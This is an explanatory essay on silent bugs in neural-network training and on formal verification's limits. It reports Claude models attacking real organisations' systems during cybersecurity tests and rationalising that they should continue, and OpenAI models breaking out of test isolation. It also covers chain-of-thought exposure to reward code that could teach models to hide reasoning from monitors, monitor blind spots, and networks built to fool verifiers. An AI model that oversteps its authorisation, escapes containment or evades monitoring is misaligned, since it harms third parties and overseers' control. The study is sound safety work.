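The distance h can't be too small. If the loss is slightly above 1 and the program stores it as a 32-bit number, rounding the two losses can put the estimate off by as much as 0.6 when h is one ten-millionth, but by only 0.00006 when h is one thousandth. Testing every weight separately would take too long in a large network, so developers can move all the weights at once in a random direction and compare the change in the loss with the change calculated from the gradient.

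This test is good at finding wrong derivatives, but it can't find an error in the objective. It would have missed BLOOM's bug too, because clipping happens after the program has computed the gradient.

Comparing a program with a trusted version covers more of the training system. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides, describes how the laboratory maintains its own version of a training library that other people keep changing, and merged their changes 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, engineers train for 50 steps and require the loss, gradient size and peak memory use to match the previous version to the last bit. If anything differs, they search for the change that caused it. The test is extremely sensitive, but it misses bugs that were already in the previous version.

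Lu and colleagues argue that comparisons work less well for the largest training runs. Dividing the work among chips changes the order of additions, so even a correct program gives slightly different numbers. Developers can manage this by estimating how large the rounding differences should be and treating only larger ones as errors. Two other problems are harder to avoid. No single chip can run the whole model for comparison, and a smaller test can miss bugs that appear only at full scale.

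When developers have no trusted version to compare against, they can use property-based testing, which checks properties that should hold whatever the right answer is. For example, an untrained classifier with ten classes should give each class a probability of about one tenth, so its loss should start near log 10, or 2.3. TheDeepChecker, a tool described in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), checks the data, the starting weights and the first loss. It then checks that the network can learn a single batch, and monitors the rest of training.

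Metamorphic tests check whether the results of two related runs compare as they should. Saving and reloading a model shouldn't change its accuracy, and training with a step size of zero shouldn't change its weights. Splitting a batch into parts shouldn't change the update by more than rounding error. These three tests would have exposed the two Keras bugs and the gradient-accumulation error within minutes, but only if someone had thought to write them.

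In the discussion of *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a researcher who works on testing tools argued that writing down such rules is valuable even without proofs, because a computer can then search for violations. Another participant doubted that this would help much with AI safety, since people rarely have clean rules for what a safe system does. The researcher replied that there are useful rules, mostly about the implementation, such as that every number in a layer should be finite. A system that breaks this rule isn't working as its developers expect, though a system that follows it may still be unsafe.

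The *torchtest2* paper (2026) describes a tool that checks PyTorch models before training. The paper evaluates testing tools by inserting silent bugs into healthy models and recording which tools detect them. This avoids the main weakness of the surveys, because the researchers know how many bugs there are to find. However, the inserted bugs may be easier to find than the ones programmers make by accident.

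### Rules inferred from healthy training runs

Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, removes much of the work of thinking up rules. It runs example programs that seem to work and records which functions they call and how the model and optimiser change. It then looks for rules that held throughout, along with the conditions under which they apply. One such rule is that weights stay identical across chips if every chip is meant to hold a full copy. TrainCheck then checks new training runs against these rules as they proceed.

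Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, which they reproduced:

| Method | Errors detected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 |
| Three methods that monitor loss, accuracy and similar measures, combined | 2 |
| Two tools that check the shapes of arrays, combined | 1 |

TrainCheck detected each of the 18 errors within one training step of its first taking effect. In the small reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first happened in the second step, and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third. It identified the exact cause of 10 errors and came close to it for the other 8. It also helped find six previously unknown bugs in current libraries.

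The poor result for loss and accuracy supports Selsam and colleagues' premise that the usual measures miss silent errors. Both errors that those measures detected had stopped the model from learning at all. But the 18 detections count against their conclusion that developers need proofs to find such errors. The success rate would probably be lower for silent errors in general, because Jiang and colleagues left out problems such as badly chosen settings, which break no clear rule.

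On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had five or six similar programs to learn from. But when Jiang and colleagues applied rules from one kind of network to a bug report about a very different kind, 48 of the 100 reported violations were irrelevant. For realistic workloads, checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%.

TrainCheck depends heavily on its examples. It detected 91% of the errors it had found in the main test when the examples were two earlier runs of the same program, and 76% when they were five programs chosen at random from tutorials. Any mistake that all the examples share could become one of its rules, and the repeated random numbers in PyTorch's own tutorial show that this risk is real. TrainCheck also can't examine compiled code or code in lower-level languages, and it can't measure how large a numerical difference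 is because it records only whether arrays are equal.

Most developers still don't work this way. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a March 2026 talk, Jiang and Huang said that developers currently rely on coarse, noisy measures that they sample only occasionally.

### Which proofs would have caught these errors

For most of these errors, some proof would have exposed the problem, but a proof against a different specification would have succeeded despite it:

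| Error | Specification that exposes it | Specification that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random numbers | Workers draw their random numbers independently | The gradient is right on average |
| Gradient accumulation | Splitting a batch doesn't change the update | The gradient is the derivative of the coded loss |
| BLOOM's drifting weights | Training on many chips is equivalent to training on one | The gradient formulas are correct |
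| Claude's misrouted requests | Every request reaches a server set up for its length | Each server runs the network correctly |
| Claude's dropped tokens | The compiled program does what its source code says | The source code is correct |

Anthropic gives too little detail about the misconfiguration behind the Thai and Chinese characters to judge whether a proof would have prevented it.

Certigrad's theorem wouldn't have caught any of these errors. For example, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient is right on average, and this still holds when the random numbers repeat, because each crop is as random as it should be on its own. The repetition makes the crops too similar to one another, which makes the gradient noisier.

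For gradient accumulation, a proof would have had little advantage over a test. An attempt to prove that splitting a batch makes no difference would have failed on any two parts of unequal length, and a single test with two such parts would have failed too. Both methods require someone to state that the split and whole batches should give the same update. Formal verification requires developers to write such statements down, which may be more useful here than the proof itself.

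TrainVerify proves the kind of equivalence that BLOOM's training lacked. Lu and colleagues reproduced 14 real bugs from three frameworks, and TrainVerify caught each one in less than a minute, before any training. It also led them to two new kinds of error in one of the frameworks. But it needs an explicit plan of what each chip will compute, which Megatron-LM, one of the two systems on which BLOOM's software was based, doesn't provide. It also assumes that the low-level code, including some of the code that updates stored gradients, is correct. TrainVerify didn't exist in 2022, but it might have caught BLOOM's bug if the software had produced a plan that included the clipping.

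A proof would have had the clearest advantage over testing for the compiler bug. Anthropic found that the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and that the bug's behaviour changed with which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Tests can easily miss such a bug, but a proof that the compiler preserves the meaning of programs would cover every batch size and order of operations. The seL4 project has such a proof for some processors, but its kernel is small and doesn't depend on approximate arithmetic.

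## Errors that leave skill intact and break safety

Most experiments on neural networks' tolerance of errors measure accuracy, loss or reward. A safe system also needs the right aims and limits that prevent it from, for example, revealing private data or attacking a stranger's computer. Training does not generally tend to repair errors in these properties, because it corrects an error only as far as the error raises the recorded loss. An error that leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it can survive any amount of training.

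Researchers and companies have described several cases in which a system kept its skill while an error removed a safeguard or reversed an aim. Like the surveys of bugs, these cases can't show how common such errors are.

### The reversed reward in GPT-2

OpenAI's researchers made the sign error while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write cheerful text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) explains the method. People read four possible continuations of a passage from a book and chose the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score, r. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations that scored higher.

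A language model that pursues such a score without restraint ends up writing incoherent text. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty, so that the full reward was

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the model being trained is likely to write text that the original would rarely write.

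A reorganisation of the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't give the arithmetic, but their description fits a bug that reversed the penalty's sign twice, which restored it, and the sign of r only once. Training in effect maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), so GPT-2 learned to write the text that people liked least, in natural English.

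In an invented example, a passage has four possible continuations and β is 0.5. The cheerful continuation scores 1, the gloomy one −1, the sexually explicit one −5 and gibberish 0. With the correct signs, the ideal model multiplies each continuation's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Continuation | Original model | Correct reward | Only r reversed | All of R reversed |
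|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | 98.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Gloomy | 49% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Explicit | 1% | almost 0% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Gibberish | one in a trillion | almost 0% | almost 0% | 100% |

Reversing all of R turns the penalty into a bonus for text that the original model would almost never write, so training favors gibberish. Reversing only r leaves the writing fluent but moves nearly all the probability to the continuation with the lowest score.

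In the real run, labellers had sensible instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The bug rewarded the model for the text they rated lowest, so it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a remedy borrowed from Toyota, where any worker can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. A labeller with a similar power could have stopped the training.

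Shah expected developers to notice a reversed reward long before the system became a threat. In this case they noticed it after a single run, and GPT-2 was far too weak to be dangerous. But they noticed it because the output was obviously offensive. If people had given their lowest scores to subtly false medical advice, the same bug would have made the model produce such advice fluently, and a quick look at a few samples might not have revealed the error.

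The case also weakens the argument that a reversed reward affects a system from the start of training, before it is capable. GPT-2 had learned to write before the researchers applied any reward. Today's developers also give a language model most of its skill before they apply a reward, so a sign error in the reward acts on a system that is already capable.

This was an implementation error, because the formula in the design had the right signs. It was also an error in the objective, which Certigrad's main theorem doesn't cover. An attempt to prove that the code computes R as written would have failed at the wrong sign, but a short test would also have revealed the error. Reorganising code shouldn't change what it computes, so the researchers could have trained for a few steps with the old and new versions and compared the results, as Argonne's engineers do.

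The same project also produced an undesirable result without any bug. When the researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise, it copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles. The researchers thought the human summaries better captured the overall message, and suspected that labellers who wanted to work quickly had rewarded copying because it is easy to check. The specification was wrong, and a proof that the code maximised the labellers' preferences would have succeeded.

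### A false guarantee of privacy

Someone who can query a trained network may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can do this. Suppose an attacker studies a trained network and sometimes claims that a certain example was in the data. Let TPR be how often the attacker makes this claim when it is true, and FPR how often when it is false. The guarantee is that, for every example and every method of attack,

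(TPR − δ)/FPR < e^ε

where δ is a tiny allowance and ε measures the loss of privacy. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. When ε is 0.21 and δ is negligible, true claims can be at most about 1.23 times as frequent as false ones.

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can contribute to the gradient, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The noise hides each example's contribution but also makes learning harder, so the resulting model is usually less accurate.

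A method called Backpropagation Clipping seemed to avoid most of that loss of accuracy. Its published code trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21, better than the previous state of the art by a factor of 30. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the privacy claim with an attack.

They took one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a small checkerboard in its corner. They then trained 100,000 networks on the ordinary data and another 100,000 on the same data plus this image. To attack a network, they guessed that it had trained on the image if its loss on the image was below 2.64.

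| | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss, ε | 0.21 | More than 2.79 |
| True claims for each false claim | At most about 1.23 | About 28 |
| The same ratio, allowing for chance | | At least 16 |

The attack correctly flagged 4.9% of the networks that had trained on the image and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the others. The real privacy loss was therefore more than ten times the claimed value. An audit gives only a lower limit, so a better attack might have shown an even larger loss.

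The cause was a misplaced division. The program averaged its loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, so the programmers assumed that one example could move the gradient by at most 1/4,096 of the limit. But the program applied the limit after the division, so a single example could still move it by the full limit. With the published settings, the limit was 0.01, but the program added noise suited to a limit of 0.0000024, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096.

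The network trained normally because the bug reduced the noise, which made learning easier. Tramèr and colleagues report that the correct amount of noise makes the model significantly worse, so a developer who compared the two versions by accuracy would have chosen the one with the bug. The BLOOM bug and the gradient-accumulation error, by contrast, slightly reduced performance, which a sensitive test might have detected.

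Backpropagation Clipping's developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise in their code to match the theory. The theory was sound, so this was an implementation error, and an attempt to prove the code correct would have failed at the false assumption about how much one example can contribute. Tramèr and colleagues also give a simple test. If the claimed limit for one example held, the gradient of a batch could never be longer than the batch size times that limit, but in this program it was.

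Testing can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't prove one. If the attack had failed, another image or a cleverer attack might still have succeeded. Privacy is therefore one of the strongest reasons to write formal proofs about training code, especially since Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

The audit used 200,000 networks, but 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed value with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics chip. Large models are too expensive to train even a few dozen times, so *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines audits that need only one training run, though these can underestimate the privacy loss. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes also inspecting the program's internals, because modern privacy software combines many parts and an auditor who sees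 only inputs and outputs can easily miss a fault in one of them.

### Reasoning that the reward code should not have seen

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers search this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive, which works best if the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the reasoning away from the code that computes rewards.

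Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a solved task and deducts 0.3 if the text it receives mentions cheating. If the grader receives only the answer, a model that cheats successfully gets 1 point whether or not its reasoning admits it. If the grader also receives the reasoning, a model that admits to cheating gets 0.7 and one that cheats without admitting it still gets 1. Training then favours not mentioning cheating, but the share of tasks the model appears to solve needn't change.

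In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science and mathematics. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

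Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for previous models. The rise is small, and Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, so the test can't show whether the error contributed. Another test is somewhat reassuring. The model solved maths problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words.

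The company judged the overall risk from the model to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. It had also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that together they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models."

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was more critical. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning), its researchers point out that this was at least the second such accident. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The researchers warn that training can smooth over many such problems, which makes them hard to notice even if they still affect a model's behaviour.

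Redwood Research argues that someone who read 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of the examples are affected, the chance of seeing at least one is about 99.98%, provided that the reader knows what to look for. For the smaller error, the chance would have been below 1%. A proof would have had a clear advantage there, and its specification is short:

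reward(task, reasoning, answer) = reward(task, other reasoning, answer)

for every task, every answer and every pair of reasoning texts. The grader may itself be a neural network, but the proof doesn't have to cover its weights. It only has to establish that the surrounding program never passes the reasoning to the grader, which is an ordinary question about software and resembles seL4's proof that one application can't change another's data without permission. Redwood Research suggests the corresponding test, which is to alter the reasoning in many samples and see whether the reward changes.

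The reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, also reached the graders, but Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it. If so, the fault was in the specification, and a proof can't show that a system meets a requirement nobody has settled on.

The harm from these errors may have been small. OpenAI found that it had made the same mistake with several released models. Its paper *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in how well people can monitor the models' reasoning, though it can't exclude effects that are harder to measure. A Redwood Research writer also doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models, in his view, reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Nobody has shown that such an error made a model deceptive, but the errors gave developers less reason to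 trust one of the methods they would use to detect deception.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed errors outside the neural network, in software environments meant to contain models during testing. Before a release, developers measure how well a model can break into computers, usually with its normal safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests.

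The instructions stated that each model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

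These errors didn't reduce the models' skill. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models pursued no goal beyond the assigned exercise, though in some cases they tried to stop, and one ended its attack after identifying the systems as real. Skill tests measure whether a model succeeds and aren't designed to show whether it stayed within the exercise.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

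The strongest evidence comes from tests in which researchers restarted the model Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record of the incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it.

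The incidents therefore required both an open connection and a model that would use it. The design called for isolation, so the open connection was an implementation error, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. A proof that the configuration allowed no route to the internet could also have prevented them, if it described the environment the partner actually used. A program could have done the same by trying to reach an outside address before each test and cancelling the test if it got through.

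Neither would have made the models less reckless. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training but found no single cause. Without a known bug or a precise definition of recklessness, a proof about the training code has nothing to rule out. The instructions also didn't state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

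On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A proof that the environment matched its design would have succeeded but would not have prevented the incident, because the design relied on the model's restraint.

Monitoring offers some protection when isolation fails, but it can fail for separate reasons. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because of a weakness in its design. It worked as designed, but the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment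 as simulated.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Trying to reach an outside address at the start would probably not have revealed the problem, because the isolation held until the models found a weakness in it. Yudkowsky's argument from computer security applies to this case, so proofs about the software that contains a model are worth more here than in the Anthropic incidents, where a simple test would have been enough.

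## Whether a proof about the mathematics holds for the running network

A proof that a network is safe protects people only if it applies to the system that runs. Most proofs about trained networks don't quite apply to that system, because verifiers analyse a network that uses real-number arithmetic and the one that runs uses floating-point arithmetic.

### Sums that depend on the machine

The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The 32-bit result also depends on the order of the terms, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

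A network's computation consists largely of long sums, and people who verify a network seldom know the order in which the final system will add the terms. Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons. Chips add numbers in parallel, which can change the result from run to run. Software may choose among several algorithms for the same layer, depending on the workload, or merge neighbouring layers to save time. ONNX, the file format verifiers commonly use to read a network, doesn't record the order of operations.

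These differences rarely change which class a classifier picks, but a proof has to cover even the inputs where two classes are almost tied.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if, whenever it returns "true", the network has the property in real-number arithmetic. It is practically sound if a "true" result also guarantees the property for every output the running network can produce, whatever order of addition its chip and software use. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't make it practically sound, because the verifier still analyses the real-number network.

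Verifiers that carry ranges through the network guard against their own rounding by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. The range then always contains the exact answer, but it can miss the answer that the network gives. Suppose a 32-bit program adds 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, whose exact sum is 2:

| Order of addition | Result | Range computed in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | 2 | 2 to 2 |
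| 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | 0 to 4 |

A verifier that adds in the first order calculates that the answer must be exactly 2, but a network that adds in the second order returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that the verifier's range contains the network's answer if the verifier always adds in the same order as the network. If the network may use any order, the range can miss a possible answer. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest before adding doesn't solve the problem. A verifier could use the order that gives the lowest possible result, but the researchers suspect that no fast method can find that order in general. More elaborate ways of tracking ranges have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they do nearly the same calculation.

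To test real verifiers, researchers built networks whose hidden behaviour appears only under a particular precision or order of addition. One classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. Another, running on a graphics chip, classified 0.11% correctly when given the images one at a time and 98.11% when given them in groups of ten.

They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the networks, with 100 images each. A practically sound verifier would have detected the hidden behaviour every time.

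| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Verifiers that always detected it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 |
| Order of addition, easy case | 8 |
| Order of addition, harder case | 4 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 |

The eight verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. The last four detected the harder case, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because nothing in the methods guarantees detection. The hardest case is partly hypothetical, since its hidden behaviour appeared in none of the eight computing environments they tried. The precision failures are more worrying because developers often run a network at a different precision from the verifier's.

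These networks were deliberately built to fool verifiers, so the results don't show that an honestly trained network behaves differently from what was proved about it. The results matter most to someone who receives a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to check it.

### Earlier attacks and the verifier's own errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, refuted proofs about an ordinary trained network by finding inputs that a verifier had declared safe but that the network misclassified in floating-point arithmetic. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only when the verifier and the network use different precision.

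In 2021 Zombori and colleagues exploited a different weakness, numerical errors in the optimisation software inside some verifiers. Such an error can make a proof wrong even for a network that computes with exact real numbers.

Errors of this kind are easier to remove. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how researchers did so for a verifier called Marabou. Verifying Marabou would be nearly infeasible, so they made it produce a proof that a much simpler program could check. The first checker used floating-point numbers and had not been proved correct. Its successor uses exact arithmetic, and its developers proved it correct. However, even a perfect checker only confirms a statement about the real-number network.

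Cordeiro and colleagues see the gap as a problem of programming languages. The training code, the exported file and the running program each describe the network, and nobody has proved that the descriptions agree. The ONNX file format doesn't define its operations exactly. Its entry for convolution, a standard operation in image networks, has one sentence of explanation and no formula. Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally have a single language for the training code, the arithmetic and the properties to prove. Another option is to verify the low-level code directly, but existing tools don't work well on code as large and complex as a neural network's.

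### The margin argument

A proof can survive rounding if it leaves enough room. Let m(x) be the ideal network's margin on input x, the score of the right class minus the score of its closest rival. Let m̂(x) be the same margin in the running network. Suppose a verifier has shown that m(x) is at least μ for every x in a region, and that the two margins never differ by more than d anywhere in that region. Then

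m̂(x) ≥ m(x) − d ≥ μ − d

If μ is larger than d, the running network's margin is positive, so it picks the right class throughout the region.

The limit d has to hold for every input in the region. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines such a limit for networks with weights rounded to save space, as the largest difference between the outputs of the original and compressed networks over a set of inputs.

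For rounding in a single layer, numerical analysts have a standard formula. If a program multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the products, then, leaving aside numbers too large or too small for the format, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. The formula holds for every order of addition, so there is no need to find the worst one. A similar formula for plain sums shows that adding 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in any order gives a result within about 6 of the true value. This range is loose, but it includes the 0 that the verifier's range left out.

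Suppose a network with one layer computes its margin as a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, with weights between −0.1 and 0.1. The absolute values of the products add up to at most 100, which gives these limits:

| Arithmetic | d |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.00000000001 |
| 32-bit | 0.006 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 63 |

If a verifier shows that the ideal margin is at least 0.05, the 32-bit network's margin is at least 0.044, so the property holds for that network too. If the verified margin is only 0.002, the proof doesn't establish the property for the 32-bit network, but it does for the 64-bit one. Almost no proof would carry over to 16-bit arithmetic, because the margin can't exceed 100.

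Deeper networks need a larger allowance for error, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives and adds some of its own. If each layer at most doubles the incoming error and adds up to 0.001, the total error is at most 0.001 after one layer, 0.007 after three and about 1 after ten.

The same reasoning applies to any departure from the ideal network for which someone can calculate d. However, no realistic margin is large enough to cover a flipped exponent bit. Mixture-of-experts models are also a hard case, because a rounding error can change which sub-networks they use.

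### Why usual closeness is not a bound

By a rough estimate, if the weights in this example are random, the 32-bit error on a typical input is less than a millionth, thousands of times smaller than the guaranteed limit of 0.006. However, the largest error measured on many inputs can't be used as d, because the proof also has to hold for inputs that no one tried.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows how a proof about the mathematics can fail to hold for the running network. It examines a certifier, a program that checks whether a classifier would give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a given one. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If the margin exceeds L × ε, no image within that distance can change the answer. The certifier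 computes in exact arithmetic, and its developers had formally verified it, but only for a network that computes with real numbers.

The certifier overestimates L, but Murray found that this doesn't compensate for the network's rounding errors. For each of three image classifiers, he stopped looking after finding 30 false certificates, in which the certifier had approved an image although the 32-bit network classified a nearby image differently. But the distances were at most about two millionths, far too small to matter in practice. He found no false certificates when he tried ordinary test images at the usual distances.

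He then altered the weights of the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the alteration. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual distance, but a search proved it wrong about 24 of them. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The original certificates had held up only because the rounding errors were small, and the certifier doesn't check their size.

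Measured errors are more suitable for detecting a faulty or dishonest computer. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to check a network's results when different machines round differently. It combines guaranteed limits on rounding with percentiles of measured errors. A result outside the usual range is a good reason to investigate. But if the threshold is the 99.9th percentile, one measured error in a thousand is larger, so the threshold can't serve as d.

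### Certificates for floating-point networks

Murray repaired the certifier by calculating the missing limit. The certifier knows the running network's margin at x and needs to know that it stays positive at any nearby input x′. The Lipschitz constant applies only to the ideal network, since rounding can make the real output jump between two inputs however close they are. The argument therefore moves from the running network to the ideal one at x, uses the Lipschitz constant to get from x to x′, and then returns to the running network. Each move between the two networks requires an allowance for rounding:

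m̂(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ is the allowance at x, and E₂ is a limit that holds everywhere within ε of it.

Suppose L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, so the margin can fall by at most 0.36 in real arithmetic. If the two allowances add up to 0.05, an image with a margin of 0.50 passes with 0.09 to spare. An image with a margin of 0.40 passes the old check but fails the new one. The classifier may still be right about every image near it, but the certifier can no longer guarantee this.

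The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. For most networks it approved only slightly fewer images than before:

| Test images | Approved if rounding is ignored | Approved with worst-case rounding | Approved with partly measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
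| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The method in the last column uses measurements but keeps the guarantee. The certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the difference at x. It then adds the tiny guaranteed limit on the 64-bit network's own error to get a true limit on the error at x. For the inputs around x, it uses the 64-bit run to set a tighter limit on the size of the numbers inside the network, and calculates the rounding error from that.

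The loss is largest for the photographs because their input values are large compared with the distance ε, and larger numbers have larger rounding errors. A classifier of handwritten characters with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points. An older verifier, ERAN, also allows for rounding, but its 32-bit mode worked well only for the digits, and it verified at most 0.02% of the images on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

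The certificates assume that the machine rounds the result of every operation to the nearest representable number in the standard way. Murray ran his networks with a simple program on one processor thread, because the usual TensorFlow code turns very small numbers into zero. He extends the theory to such code on paper, but not to merged operations or special-purpose chips. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. It covers only a simple kind of network and certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Many chips add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which should allow tighter limits, but he leaves this to future work.

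### TorchLean's shared definition

A proof can also describe the wrong network for reasons other than rounding. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and load the file into a verifier. If the training program and the verifier treat the edges of an image differently, for example, the verifier may produce a valid proof about a different network from the one in use.

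TorchLean avoids this step by using a single definition of the network, a graph of basic operations written in Lean, to run the network, compute its gradients and prove properties of it. The graph can use real numbers for mathematical proofs, ranges for verification, or an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic in which Lean can reason about every bit. George and colleagues prove that this model's basic operations give the same results as exact calculation followed by rounding, as long as no number overflows or becomes undefined.

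The exact model is very slow. In one experiment, refining a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch. For speed, TorchLean relies on graphics-chip code that the proofs don't cover. Its users must assume that this code agrees closely enough with the definition, including in its rounding and order of addition, the details that Szász and colleagues exploited. TorchLean therefore removes differences between the exported file and the original network, but not those between the definition and the chip's computation. It does make the assumption about the chip explicit, so someone can test it or try to prove it.

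TorchLean's verified results so far are on small networks. In one test, a single-layer classifier correctly identified 349 of 360 handwritten digits, and Lean certified 318 of the 360.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

Another option is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which is easier to prove things about. The computer stores each number as a whole number of equal steps. With steps of 1/256, for example, 0.1 becomes 26/256, or about 0.1016. Rounding to the nearest step changes a number by at most half a step, whatever its size. Adding these whole numbers is exact as long as nothing exceeds the allowed range, so the order of addition makes no difference.

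Szász and colleagues consider this a promising route to practically sound verification. Cordeiro and colleagues also note that whole-number arithmetic avoids some problems of floating-point arithmetic but needs different verification methods.

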